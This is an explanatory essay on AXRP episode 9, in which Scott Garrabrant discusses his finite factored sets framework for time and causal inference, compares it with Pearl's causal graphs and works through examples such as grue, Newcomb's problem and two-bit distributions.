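# AXRP Episode 9: Scott Garrabrant on finite factored sets

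## The interview and the problem it starts from

Daniel Filan's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, released on 24 June 2021, is the ninth episode of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), a series of long interviews with researchers who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. The guest, Scott Garrabrant, has a doctorate in combinatorics from UCLA and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. He discusses finite factored sets, his mathematical framework for reasoning about time and causality without the usual diagrams of arrows.

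Filan opens with a warning: more than other episodes, this one assumes that listeners already know the material, and they may want to watch or read an explanation of the mathematics first. One existed. MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk that Garrabrant gave on 23 May 2021, has the main definitions and results, and in September Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, supplied the full proofs. The conversation wanders further than either. It takes in infinite sets, the possible uses for AI safety, Garrabrant's working habits and an earlier framework called Cartesian frames. But it starts with Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causality Garrabrant wants to improve on. (Garrabrant is an admirer. In the talk he calls Pearl's approach the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein.)

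### What Pearl's method does

A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that do not overlap and together cover the whole set. For example, the question "is the number even?" partitions the six faces of a die into {2, 4, 6} and {1, 3, 5}. A partition works like a variable in statistics, whose value is the part containing the face that came up. "Which face came up?" is a finer partition than "is it even?", and "is it even?" is coarser, because anyone who knows which face came up also knows whether it is even. The common refinement of two partitions groups together the possibilities that have the same answers to both questions. For "is it even?" and "is it above three?", it has four parts, which are {2}, {1, 3}, {4, 6} and {5}.

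Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. In symbols, P(x and y) = P(x) × P(y) for every pair of values. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds for each value of the third: P(x and y | z) = P(x | z) × P(y | z).

A causal graph, also called a directed acyclic graph, consists of variables and arrows that run from cause to effect, with no loops. Suppose that a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and that a neighbour phones the owner when the alarm rings. The graph has arrows from burglary and from earthquake to alarm, and one from alarm to phone call. Burglary and earthquake are independent until the owner learns that the alarm rang. Then news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, since the earthquake already explains the alarm. The phone call, by contrast, is evidence of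 a burglary only until the owner knows whether the alarm rang.

A rule called d-separation covers both cases. This is a rough version of the statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). A path between two variables is any chain of arrows connecting them, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if the arrows on both sides of it point into it, as they do at the alarm on the path from burglary to earthquake. A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. The Markov condition guarantees that d-separated variables are independent given that set. The faithfulness condition is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences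 beyond those the graph forces.

Chapter 2 of Pearl's book *Causality*, the chapter Garrabrant singles out in the interview, reverses this reasoning. Pearl (2013), in *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, describes how to search data without time stamps for patterns of conditional independence, infer a fragment of causal structure from each pattern, and combine the fragments. Suppose X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y, with no other independences. Only one causal graph on these three variables fits, X → Y ← Z, so we can infer from the statistics alone that Y is an effect of the other two. If instead X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y, three graphs fit: the chain X → Y → Z, the same chain reversed, and Y as a common cause. Nobody can tell from the data which is right. If there may be unmeasured common causes, even the first pattern is less conclusive, as the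 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because a hidden cause of X and Y and another of Y and Z would also produce it.

At the talk, audience member Ramana Kumar doubted that any of this could work without data from interventions, which are experiments where someone sets a variable by hand. Andrew Critch answered that the joint distribution is enough for some graphs, except in a measure-zero set of cases that depend on exact coincidences among the probabilities.

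### Someone has to choose the variables

Garrabrant has two related complaints about this. One concerns the phrase "given a collection of variables", which he told the audience, in MIRI's transcript, is "actually hiding a lot of the work". Before Pearl's method can start, a person has to have divided the world into variables such as burglaries, earthquakes and alarms. The paper gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons flawlessly about the wrong variables. Garrabrant would like the reasoner to be able to work out the variables too, or at least to compare different ways of choosing them.

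An obvious repair is to start with the bare set of possibilities and treat every partition of it as a variable, instead of choosing which variables to use. The number of variables then grows fast. Two yes-or-no variables give four possibilities and 15 partitions. When Filan asks why the new theory has so few pictures, Garrabrant points out that a graph with ten yes-or-no nodes already has 1,024 possibilities, and an "obnoxiously huge" number of partitions of those. The bigger problem is that many of these variables are deterministic functions of one another, as "is it even?" is of "which face?", and the other complaint about Pearl's method is that it handles such variables badly.

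There is a clean test of this complaint in a later paper. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, take X to be a list of numbers, Y the mean of the list, and Z the mean plus some independent noise. So the list might be 2, 4 and 9, the mean is 5, and Z might come out at 6. Three facts hold:

- X and Z are independent given Y. Someone who knows the mean learns nothing more about Z from the list.
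- Y and Z are independent given X. Someone who has the list can compute the mean, so Z has nothing left to add about it.
- Z depends on X and Y taken together. It is, after all, a noisy copy of Y.

No causal graph has d-separations that match all three. To see why, suppose that one did. Since Z depends on the other two, the graph must contain an open path, one without colliders, from Z to X or to Y. Follow it from Z and stop at whichever of the two comes first. If that is Y, then this stretch of path never touches X, so knowing X cannot block it, and X fails to d-separate Y from Z. If it is X, the same argument shows that Y fails to d-separate X from Z. Either way one of the first two facts has gone missing from the graph. (The general principle at work is the intersection axiom, which d-separation always obeys and probabilities sometimes don't. In the May talk Garrabrant had already dropped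 this axiom from the new framework, on the grounds that nobody should have wanted it.)

The natural diagram, X → Y → Z, matches the first and third facts but not the second, so it violates faithfulness. People usually dismiss such violations as numerical coincidences, but this one can't be dismissed that way because it holds however the numbers and the noise are distributed.

It is less clear how much damage this does to Pearl. By 1990, researchers had a rule for graphs with deterministic variables, called D-separation with a capital D, and *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) still uses it. According to *Causal Networks* (2013), the rule also counts a path as blocked when the known variables determine some variable on it. Garrabrant and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that even this rule does not cover the mean-and-noise case. In the graph X → Y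 → Z, where Y is a function of X, conditioning on X determines Y. Y is an endpoint of the path from Y to Z, so the path is blocked as long as its endpoints count as being on it.

The milder claim that Garrabrant made in the interview still holds. He told Filan that Pearl has tools that allow for determinism, but that with them "the ability to do inference is much worse". D-separation works on a graph in which someone has already marked the deterministic variables, so it helps less when a person starts with 15 partitions, or many more, and no graph.

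### Agents that predict themselves

Garrabrant's interest in this comes from embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and act on. Such an agent's thinking is itself a physical process that the agent or others can model and modify. The agent chooses an action using a model of what the action will lead to. That model is roughly an abstract version of the actual future, so an accurate diagram of the agent needs two variables for the same future at different levels of detail.

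Filan turns this into a puzzle about the board game Go. A player predicts what will happen after a certain move, plays it, and the prediction comes true. If the prediction is a function of what happens, there should be an arrow from outcome to prediction. There is also an arrow from prediction to move, because the player chose the move based on the prediction, and an arrow from move to outcome, because the move affects what happens next. The three arrows form a loop, and causal graphs may not contain loops.

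Garrabrant replies that the first arrow is the mistake. The prediction ("white loses the corner") is a coarser version of the outcome, which includes every stone played along the way. In the new framework, a coarse description is never later than a finer description of the same thing. This follows from the definition of "before", since whatever is enough to settle the fine question also settles the coarse one. So the prediction can come before the move, and the move before the full outcome, without forming a loop. Garrabrant adds that anyone who insists on graphs should at least leave the link between prediction and outcome undirected, because it is logical and not causal.

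MIRI's *Saving Time*, a short essay that Garrabrant published on 18 May 2021, explains why graphs make this hard to say. An arrow that follows the deterministic function runs from the detailed variable to the coarse one, which is backwards for every case he cares about. One could omit that arrow and put the coarse variable upstream instead. But then anyone may add a second copy of the coarse variable downstream of the detailed one, since the copy contains no new information, and the graph doesn't show which copy is the real one. In a stranger example, two programs read each other's source code, and each cooperates because it can prove that the other will, so each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's. Garrabrant wants to say that an abstract proof of cooperation comes first and both programs actually run later.

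The Go answer has a gap, which Filan had found a little earlier in the conversation, because players' guesses can be wrong. If a player expects white to lose the corner and white lives, the prediction is not a function of the outcome, however coarsely the outcome is described. Garrabrant grants this, and says that one won't quite get the ordering where the model is only a noisy approximation. His defence is that people always analyse systems at some level of detail, and that two pocket calculators are perfectly linked in any sensible high-level description, even though they are not perfectly linked as physical objects. This works well for calculators but is less convincing for Go players, whose forecasts often fail. In the paper, Garrabrant writes only that the framework "possibly" gives us the tools to straighten such loops out.

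### Newcomb's problem

Filan then tries the idea on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A being called Omega simulates Filan and offers him two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other holds a lot of money if Omega predicted that he would take only that box, and almost none if it predicted that he would take both. If Omega is always right, the prediction and the choice match perfectly, and Filan asks in what sense the prediction is a coarser, or less detailed, version of anything.

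None, Garrabrant answers, and here there is no need for coarse versions. There is just one thing, what Filan does, which goes into Omega's filling of the boxes and also into Filan's taking of them. It occupies a single point in what Garrabrant calls logical time, the order in which facts depend on one another. The case feels like a loop only because logical time puts the decision before the filling of the boxes and physical time puts it after. (This is a slight retreat. Five weeks before, in *Saving Time*, MIRI had Garrabrant placing "an abstract model of the action" ahead of the filling of the boxes in this same problem.)

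The real difficulty arises when Filan can see into Omega. If he partly simulates Omega in turn and reads a prediction of what he is about to do, his action depends on a prediction of that same action, which is a loop. But the prediction can't be complete, because a full record of his computation would have to fit inside that computation along with everything else in it, and because he could read the prediction and do the opposite. He must instead be reading something less detailed, an abstract fact or a proof about what he will do. The complete run of his reasoning is the refined version of that fact, so the two can occur at different times.

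The point about size is a good one. The point about spite also counts against the device, because "he will take one box" has about as little detail as a prediction can have, and a contrary Filan can still falsify it. When he does, the prediction is not a coarse version of his act, so the device doesn't apply. It handles cases where the agent goes along with an accurate prediction, but it doesn't explain why an agent would.

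### Variable non-realism

When Filan first pressed him on whether real agents involve strict determinism, Garrabrant said he felt he was "dancing around" his true disagreement with Pearl, which was about what variables are. In Pearl's picture, each variable is a separate thing that "listens to" certain others. Garrabrant holds that "there's nothing real about the variables beyond their information content", a view he calls variable non-realism. If X and X′ are copies of each other, he thinks it makes no sense to ask which of them Y listens to, whereas in Pearl's picture the two answers give different causal graphs.

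Garrabrant calls this the biggest philosophical difference between the two frameworks, but he is unsure how it relates to the complaint about determinism. He tells Filan that determinism is in one sense the real crux and in another "distracting from the real crux", then adds, "I'm not really sure." His hesitation is understandable, because variables that completely determine one another are exactly the ones that non-realism merges into one, so it is hard to hold either complaint without the other.

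The commenter cousin_it illustrated a drawback of this view under the copy of the talk on the forum LessWrong, *Finite Factored Sets*. Alice knows the numbers in three envelopes, and Bob knows the numbers in ten, including Alice's three. They may never have spoken, Alice may have told Bob her three numbers and he opened only the other seven, or Bob may have opened all ten and told Alice about three. Most people would give a different answer in each case about whose knowledge caused whose. The framework puts Alice's knowledge strictly before Bob's in all three cases, because it depends on fewer envelopes. To cousin_it, this looked less like causation than like "depends on fewer basic facts".

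Garrabrant partly agreed, and gave this as a reason for speaking of time rather than causality. He attributed most of the remaining disagreement to variable non-realism, the view that there is nothing more to say about Alice's knowledge, as a physical thing, than what information it contains. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave another argument in Garrabrant's favor. If Alice reads her envelopes correctly in every possible world, then nobody can change what she perceives without changing the envelopes, and the three stories differ only in worlds that the model has already ruled out. Christiano wrote that a lot therefore depends on whether one considers only possible worlds.

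## Factorizations, histories and the definition of time

The envelopes in the story about Alice and Bob are examples of what Garrabrant calls factors, and he defines time entirely in terms of them. A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that whenever we choose one part from each partition, exactly one element of the set lies in all the chosen parts. These partitions are the factors. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one factorization of it.

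Filan explains this with the points of a plane. Asking for the x coordinate partitions the plane into vertical lines, and asking for the y coordinate partitions it into horizontal ones. Each vertical line meets each horizontal line at exactly one point, so the two partitions are a factorization. The plane has infinitely many points, so it isn't a *finite* factored set, but the columns and rows of a chessboard work the same way. The questions "which face came up?" and "is it even?" do not factorize the six faces of a die, because no face is both a three and even.

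Garrabrant presents factorization as the multiplicative counterpart of partition. A partition breaks a set into parts whose sizes add up to the size of the set. A factorization breaks it into factors, and multiplying the number of parts in each factor gives the size of the set. For example, a board with 8 columns and 8 rows has 8 × 8 = 64 squares.

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations:

- the single factor "which number is it?", with four parts;
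- "small or large?", which is {0, 1} against {2, 3}, together with "even or odd?", which is {0, 2} against {1, 3};
- "small or large?" together with "inner or outer?", which is {1, 2} against {0, 3};
- "even or odd?" together with "inner or outer?".

There are no others, because 4 is a product of larger-than-one numbers only as 4 or as 2 × 2, and there are just three ways to cut four things into equal halves. (The parts of a factor always have equal sizes.)

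A set of six elements has 61 factorizations. One consists of a single factor that separates all six elements. The other 60 come from arranging the elements in a grid of two rows and three columns. There are 720 such arrangements, but reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the factorization, so each one is counted 12 times. The same reasoning gives 1 + 840 + 840 = 1,681 factorizations for a set of eight, with 840 from two-by-four grids and 840 from two-by-two-by-two cubes. A set of prime size has only one factorization, because a prime is not a product of smaller numbers.

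Mathematicians usually look up a sequence like 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 61 in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which had over 300,000 entries in 2021. The Bell numbers, which count the partitions of a set, are number 110. Garrabrant found no entry for the number of factorizations, even after he tweaked the sequence and dropped the degenerate cases. According to MIRI's transcript, he told the audience that this confused him very much. So he submitted the sequence himself on 30 April 2021, and it is now A338681. The entry, *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021), describes the numbers as a multiplicative analogue of the Bell numbers.

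He told Filan that the gap felt like "a very objective test" of whether the idea was new, since he is not a scholarly person and finds it hard to know what others have done. The test is fairly weak, because it shows only that nobody had submitted the count, and mathematicians routinely write sets as products. The new part seems to be his use of the many different ways to write one set as a product.

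### Which factors settle a question

Suppose that someone has picked an element of the set and kept it secret. The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values are enough to work out which part of the partition the element is in. Garrabrant defines two relations from this:

- Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- One partition is before another if the other's history contains all of its history. It is strictly before if the other's history also contains something more.

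The four two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be factored into "what is the first bit?" and "are the bits equal?", because each pair of answers fits exactly one string. A first bit of 1 and unequal bits, for example, give 10. The history of the first bit contains only the first factor. The history of the second bit contains both, because neither answer alone determines the second bit, but the two together do. The first bit is therefore strictly before the second.

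Now keep the same four strings but let the two bits themselves be the factors. The second bit's history shrinks to itself. The bits are now orthogonal, and neither is before the other. Instead, both are strictly before the question of whether they are equal, which now takes two factors to answer. Here are all four factorizations:

| Factors | History of first bit | History of second bit | History of "equal?" | What is strictly before what |
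| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first bit, "equal?" | first bit | both factors | "equal?" | first bit and "equal?" before second bit |
| first bit, second bit | first bit | second bit | both factors | both bits before "equal?" |
| second bit, "equal?" | both factors | second bit | "equal?" | second bit and "equal?" before first bit |
| "which string?" | the one factor | the one factor | the one factor | nothing |

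So the four strings have no order of their own. All of the order comes from the choice of factors, and the theory is only as good as the reasons for choosing one factorization over another. (Garrabrant's hope is to infer it from data.)

The definition of history assumes that there is always a smallest set of factors that is enough to answer a question. This isn't obvious, because two different sets might each be enough with neither containing the other. Garrabrant proves it by showing that if the sets C and D are each enough, then the factors they share are enough too. If two elements s and t agree on all the shared factors, we can build a hybrid that copies s on the factors in C and t on all the others. The hybrid always exists because a factorization has an element for every combination of values. It agrees with s on all of C and with t on all of D, so it gives the same answer as both.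 Therefore s and t give the same answer, and the shared factors are enough. Garrabrant calls the function that builds these hybrids the chimera function.

In the talk, Garrabrant connects this definition to time by comparing a history to a past light cone, the region of space and time from which something could have influenced a given event. The two match very well in his example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead, where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the states of the cells at the start. The history of a cell's state after one step consists of nine starting cells, and after two steps it is a block of 25. A cell at step one is strictly before a cell at step two if they are at most one square apart, and otherwise it isn't before it at all.

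"Before" also has a definition that doesn't mention factors. One partition is before another exactly when everything orthogonal to the second is also orthogonal to the first. Garrabrant thinks this way of looking at time would make sense even outside his framework.

### Factors are not the nodes of a graph

Garrabrant told Filan that he mostly thinks of factors as independent sources of randomness, though he hesitated over the phrase because many of his favourite parts of the framework aren't about probability. The variables in a causal graph can each be a factor only if none of them affects another. If Y depends partly on X, there is one factor for whatever goes into X and another for the extra randomness that goes into Y once X is settled, but none for Y itself.

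The first row of the table can describe such a case. Someone sends a bit down a noisy line that sometimes flips it, and the second bit is what arrives. A causal graph has two nodes, with an arrow from the bit sent to the bit received. The factored set has two factors, the bit sent and "are they equal?", meaning whether the line flipped the bit.

This only works if the line is equally likely to flip a 0 and a 1. Otherwise the flip isn't independent of the bit sent, and two factors are too few. Garrabrant and colleagues give a recipe that covers every case, with one factor for the bit sent, one for what would arrive if it were a 0, and one for what would arrive if it were a 1. These factors give eight possibilities, which map to four observable strings. They show how to do the same for any causal graph with finitely many values, and prove that one node is then strictly before another exactly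 when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. So Garrabrant's order agrees with Pearl's on the nodes of a graph, and extends that order to all the variables that aren't nodes.

### Two coins that landed alike

Conditional orthogonality is the counterpart of d-separation, and it is harder to define than the rest. If two coins are tossed and each coin is a factor, the coins are orthogonal. But if a friend then reports that they landed alike, anyone who sees one coin knows the other. The report has made the two factors dependent, just as news of the alarm did with the burglary and the earthquake.

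The obvious definition of a variable's history, as the smallest set of factors that determines it, doesn't work when we condition on the two coins matching. Either coin alone is then enough to work out the first coin. These two sets of factors have nothing in common, so there is no single smallest set.

Garrabrant therefore adds a second condition. Let E be the set of possibilities that the news leaves open. A set of factors qualifies only if we can check whether an element belongs to E by looking at those factors and the remaining ones separately. The first coin alone fails this test. Heads on the first coin is compatible with the news, and so is tails on the second, but heads followed by tails is not. Only the empty set of factors and the full pair pass, and the empty set doesn't determine how either coin landed. So the history of each coin, given that they match, is both coins. Because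 these histories overlap, the coins are not orthogonal given the news.

If the friend had instead reported that the first coin was heads, the test would succeed, because that report doesn't restrict the second coin. In general, two partitions are orthogonal given a third if their conditional histories share no factor for any answer to the third.

In the talk, Garrabrant declined to give an intuition for the second condition and defended it by its consequences. He gave an easier version in the interview. It merges factors as little as possible until E restricts each resulting factor separately, then checks whether the two partitions are orthogonal in the ordinary sense. For the matching coins, this means merging both into one factor with four values. Even so, he told Filan that he can't picture conditional orthogonality as well as d-separation, although conditional orthogonality has a shorter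 definition.

### The fundamental theorem

Nothing so far has involved probabilities. To bring them in, Garrabrant considers the distributions in which all the factors are independent, so that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its value on each factor. His fundamental theorem is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every such distribution,

P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

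for all values x, y and z. This is conditional independence, multiplied out so that nobody has to divide by zero.

The word "every" is important. If both coins are fair, the first coin is independent of whether they match, but the two are not orthogonal, because the answer to "do they match?" depends on the first coin. Make the second coin land heads 51% of the time and the independence is gone. (Garrabrant and colleagues use this example but bias the first coin, which is a slip. As long as the second coin is fair, the chance of a match is one half whatever the first coin does.)

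The proof turns events into polynomials. Let h₁ and t₁ stand for heads and tails on the first coin, and h₂ and t₂ for the second. Each possibility in an event becomes the product of its symbols, and the event's polynomial is the sum of these products. "The first coin is heads" becomes h₁h₂ + h₁t₂, which factors into h₁(h₂ + t₂), with one piece for each coin. "The coins match" becomes h₁h₂ + t₁t₂, which doesn't factor. Entanglement appears in the algebra as an irreducible piece that mixes symbols from different factors.

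One direction of the theorem is fairly easy to prove. If the histories of X and Y given z share no factor, the polynomials factor according to those histories, and the equation follows.

For the other direction, suppose that the equation holds in every allowed distribution. Then its two sides, written as polynomials, agree for all positive values of the symbols, so they must be the same polynomial. The polynomial for z therefore divides the product of the polynomials for "x and z" and "y and z". Polynomials factor uniquely into irreducible pieces, as whole numbers do into primes, so each irreducible piece of z's polynomial divides one of those two. Now suppose that some factor were in the histories of both X and Y given z. The irreducible piece that contains its symbols must divide the polynomial of "x and z" for every x, or that of "y and z" for every y. In the first case the factor isn't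 needed to work out X, and in the second it isn't needed to work out Y, so it can't be in both histories.

To check this on the coins, let z be "they match", x "the first is heads" and y "the second is heads". Then "x and z" and "y and z" are both h₁h₂, and h₁h₂ + t₁t₂ does not divide (h₁h₂)². So the coins are not orthogonal given that they match, which is correct.

Garrabrant recalled in the talk that the proof took about eight pages. Matthias Mayer, one of his later co-authors, found a more elegant proof, which Garrabrant and colleagues include. They also show that if independence holds in all allowed distributions sufficiently close to some particular one, it holds in every allowed distribution.

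The theorem has the same form as an older one about causal graphs, which says that two sets of nodes are d-separated by a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given the third in every distribution that fits the graph. The older theorem applies only to nodes, while Garrabrant's applies to any function of the factors, such as the sum of two nodes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the older theorem follows from the new one, using their method for turning graphs into factored sets. This seems to me the framework's most solid achievement, since it does not depend on anyone's view of what time or variables are.

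### Endless strings of bits

Filan asks why the sets have to be finite. Garrabrant describes two problems that arise with infinite strings of zeros and ones, where each bit is a factor.

One problem with infinite strings of bits is that the fundamental theorem fails. The questions "is the string all zeros?" and "is it all ones?" each depend on every bit, so they should not count as orthogonal. Someone checking for all zeros could stop at the first 1, but a history includes every factor that might be needed. Yet if the bits are independent, at least one of these strings has probability zero. For all zeros to have a positive probability, the chance of a zero has to approach 1 further along the string, and then the probability of all ones is zero. A question whose answer is certain is independent of everything, so these two questions are independent in every allowed distribution without being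 orthogonal.

The other is that histories may not exist. Whether the string has finitely many ones doesn't depend on the first million bits, and any endless tail of the string is enough to settle it. But no bit belongs to all of these tails, so they share no factors, and there is no smallest sufficient set. The proof with hybrids shows only that the intersection of two sufficient sets, and hence of any finite number of them, is sufficient.

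One could define the history as whatever all the sufficient sets share. The history of "finitely many ones?" would then be empty, making the question orthogonal to itself. In the finite theory, this is true only of questions whose answer is certain. Oddly, the result is right here too. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, if the bits are independent and no finite number of them can affect the answer to a yes-or-no question, the probability of a yes is zero or one. Garrabrant first called this a coincidence, then said he didn't think it was one, but he still disliked the definition because many other properties would break. In the paper he is more optimistic about merging infinitely many factors into finitely many and working with those.

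An intermediate case has finitely many factors, each of which may have infinitely many values. Filan's plane, which has only two factors, is an example. Histories exist in this case, and the paper conjectures that the fundamental theorem holds, but the polynomial proof doesn't carry over directly.

### No pictures and no category theory

The first of Filan's two complaints about the presentation was that Pearl's and Einstein's theories both come with good pictures, while this one has hardly any. Garrabrant pointed to the huge number of variables and said that a finite factored set drawn as a graph would be a row of unconnected dots, one for each source of randomness. He added that accounts of time based on entropy aren't very visual either, and that graphs perhaps just "got lucky".

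He may have given up too soon. Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (2022) explained the theory with drawings, and the 2024 paper she co-authored shows the set as a box with one axis for each factor. The box makes the coin example much easier to follow. The outcomes where the coins match are two opposite corners of a square, and no choice of rows and columns picks out just those two. But a box with more than three axes is hard to draw, while a causal graph with ten nodes fits on a page.

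The other complaint was that the theory could have been written in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them. A partition is what remains of a function when we ignore the names of its values, and Filan found sets of sets of sets of sets confusing after a while. Garrabrant agreed. He had already worked out much of the categorical version, and thought the definition of conditional orthogonality by merging factors would look quite nice in it. But he trusted his taste in category theory less, and kept changing things instead of finishing. The theory as it stands needs almost no background beyond knowing what a set is, and he didn't want to add any. Another reason to stay with plain counting was that the missing integer sequence helped with what he called the "initial sell". He offered to talk to anyone who wanted to convert the theory.

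## Inferring which variable comes first, and where this fails

So far, the order of the variables has followed from a given factorization. Garrabrant wants to infer it from data instead. A researcher records how often each outcome occurs and checks which partitions are independent. She then assumes that the independent ones are orthogonal and the dependent ones are not. Garrabrant calls the resulting list an orthogonality database. If X is strictly before Y in every factored set that fits the list, the researcher concludes that X is before Y. If the order differs between these factored sets, she concludes nothing about that pair.

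These factored sets may contain more possibilities than anyone can observe. A model consists of a factored set and a function from its elements to observable outcomes, and several elements may map to the same outcome. In the comments on MIRI's transcript of the talk, Garrabrant imagines tossing a biased coin and then rolling a six-sided die after heads or a ten-sided die after tails. There are 16 outcomes, but the model has the coin and both dice as factors, so it has 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 possibilities, each of which includes what the unrolled die would have shown. A set with a prime number of outcomes, such as seven, has only one factorization, but a larger factored set can map onto it in many ways.

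If one model fits the list, infinitely many do, because we can always add a factor that the function ignores. We can't check them one at a time, so a positive conclusion needs a proof that covers them all.

### Two bits

Suppose that the first of two bits, X, is 0 with probability 0.7. Independently of that, the bits are equal with probability 0.6. Let V be the question "are the bits equal?" and let Y be the second bit. The four outcomes then have these probabilities:

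| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = 0 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Now forget where the numbers came from and test them.

- X and V are independent. The probability that X is 0 and the bits are equal is 0.42, which is 0.7 × 0.6.
- X and Y are dependent. Both are 0 with probability 0.42, but 0.7 × 0.54 is 0.378.
- Y and V are dependent. The probability that Y is 0 and the bits are equal is 0.42, but 0.54 × 0.6 is 0.324.

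No other pair needs testing. Apart from the trivial partition, which has only one part, the four outcomes have 11 further partitions. Each has a part with just one outcome, and such a part can't be independent of any question whose answer is uncertain.

To prove that X is strictly before Y, we take any model that fits and write H(X), H(Y) and H(V) for the histories of X, Y and V in it.

1. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X. The factors in H(Y) and H(V) together are therefore enough to settle X, so H(X) lies inside the union of H(Y) and H(V).
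2. X and V are orthogonal, so H(X) and H(V) share no factor. All of H(X) must therefore lie inside H(Y).
3. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out V, so the same reasoning puts H(V) inside H(Y).
4. The answer to V is uncertain, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so H(Y) is strictly larger than H(X).

(Garrabrant's paper prints an intersection in the first step where it needs the union. Taken literally, this would leave X with an empty history, and the first bit would be certain.)

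By the same argument, V is strictly before Y. The proof holds for any number of factors, whether or not anyone can observe them. Adding true entries to the list can't overturn the result, because each new entry only rules out models.

Pearl's method can't order X and Y if those are the only variables it has. They are dependent, so X may affect Y, Y may affect X, or something else may affect both. In the talk, Garrabrant remarked that starting from a fixed collection of variables "has blinded us to the obvious next question", which is whether X is independent of X XOR Y. (XOR is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, so this is V under another name.)

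The comparison is a little unfair to Pearl. If someone supplies V as a third variable, and we ignore hidden common causes, his method infers X → Y ← V from the data, which gives the same order. With factored sets, nobody has to think of V. The idea of testing functions of the variables was not entirely new. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that does this for two binary variables.

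A longer example in the paper adds a third bit, Z, which depends on X and on V but becomes independent of each once Y is known. The paper proves that in this case X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z. Garrabrant also sketches how one might infer order when there are no independences. If three hidden coins produce five possible outcomes, the coins have only three adjustable probabilities, but an arbitrary distribution over five outcomes takes four numbers to describe. The coins therefore can't produce every distribution, and this restriction may reveal something about the factors.

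### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about which concepts are natural. In Garrabrant's version, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either green or blue. It is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could find green as contrived as we find grue, because to them green means "a grue 0 or a bleen 1", so the definitions alone don't show which pair of concepts is more natural.

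The statistics can distinguish colour from grueness. Let X in the table be the colour, with 70% of symbols green, let V be the number, with 60% zeros, and let Y be whether the symbol is grue or bleen. Colour and number are independent, because 70% of the zeros and 70% of the ones are green. Grueness depends on number, because 70% of the zeros are grue but only 30% of the ones are. By the proof above, colour and number are both strictly before grueness. Garrabrant takes this to mean that colour and number are the primitive concepts and grue is derived.

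Garrabrant described the same thing to Filan from the point of view of someone with the wrong concepts, who notices an odd connection between number and grueness, tries combining them with XOR, and invents colour. He calls this conceptual inference, and suspects that single neurons in a neural network may be grue-like concepts too.

This answers the puzzle about definitions well, but it doesn't solve Goodman's original problem. His grue things are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is green and was examined before that date, so neither property varies in the data and there are no independences to find. The ranking also depends on how the symbols came about. If a printer chose number and grueness independently, grue would be primitive and green would be derived.

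### Coincidences

The commenter cousin_it found a simple case where the inference fails. Let X be whether a pupil is above median height, and Y whether the pupil is above median age. Suppose 35% of the pupils at a school are above both medians, 35% are below both, and 15% are in each mixed group. X and Y match for 70% of pupils, and 35% of pupils are above median height and have matching values. Since 0.35 = 0.5 × 0.7, X is independent of whether X and Y match. So is Y. The proof then puts X strictly before Y and Y strictly before X, which is impossible, so no model fits. The same thing happens however strongly height and age are related, because a median always splits a group in half.

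Garrabrant replied that his method, like Pearl's, is meant for probabilities in general position, meaning that no independence arises by numerical coincidence. There is at least a warning sign in the height example. When Filan asked how to tell whether a distribution has the right form, Garrabrant suggested treating every independence as orthogonality and checking the resulting list for contradictions.

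Not every coincidence can be detected this way. Suppose Y really comes first and is 0 in 54% of cases, and X is then 1 about 22% of the time when Y is 0 and 39% of the time when Y is 1. These numbers reproduce the table of the two bits, so the method wrongly puts X first, and nothing in the data contradicts that result.

The inference fails even for two fair coins. Let X and Y be the coins, and V whether they match. All four outcomes have probability one quarter, and any two of the three variables are independent. If we read these independences as orthogonality, X shares no factor with Y or V, so it is orthogonal to Y and V taken together. But Y and V together determine X, so X would have to be orthogonal to itself, which is possible only if its value is certain. The theory can easily describe two fair coins, but it can't recover that description from the tosses. Another commenter, michaelcohen,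 thought something fundamental might need to be reworked.

Cousin_it then asked which coincidences are acceptable. Let X be "has no car on Monday" and Y be "has no car on Tuesday". The two-bit table, with 0 meaning "yes", would fit a town where 70% of people have no car on Monday, and overnight 40% of them get one while 40% of the owners lose theirs. Because the two rates are equal, X is independent of whether a person's car ownership changed, and the method correctly puts Monday first. If only 10% of the owners lost their cars, X would no longer be independent of the change, and the method would give no order, even though Monday would still come before Tuesday.

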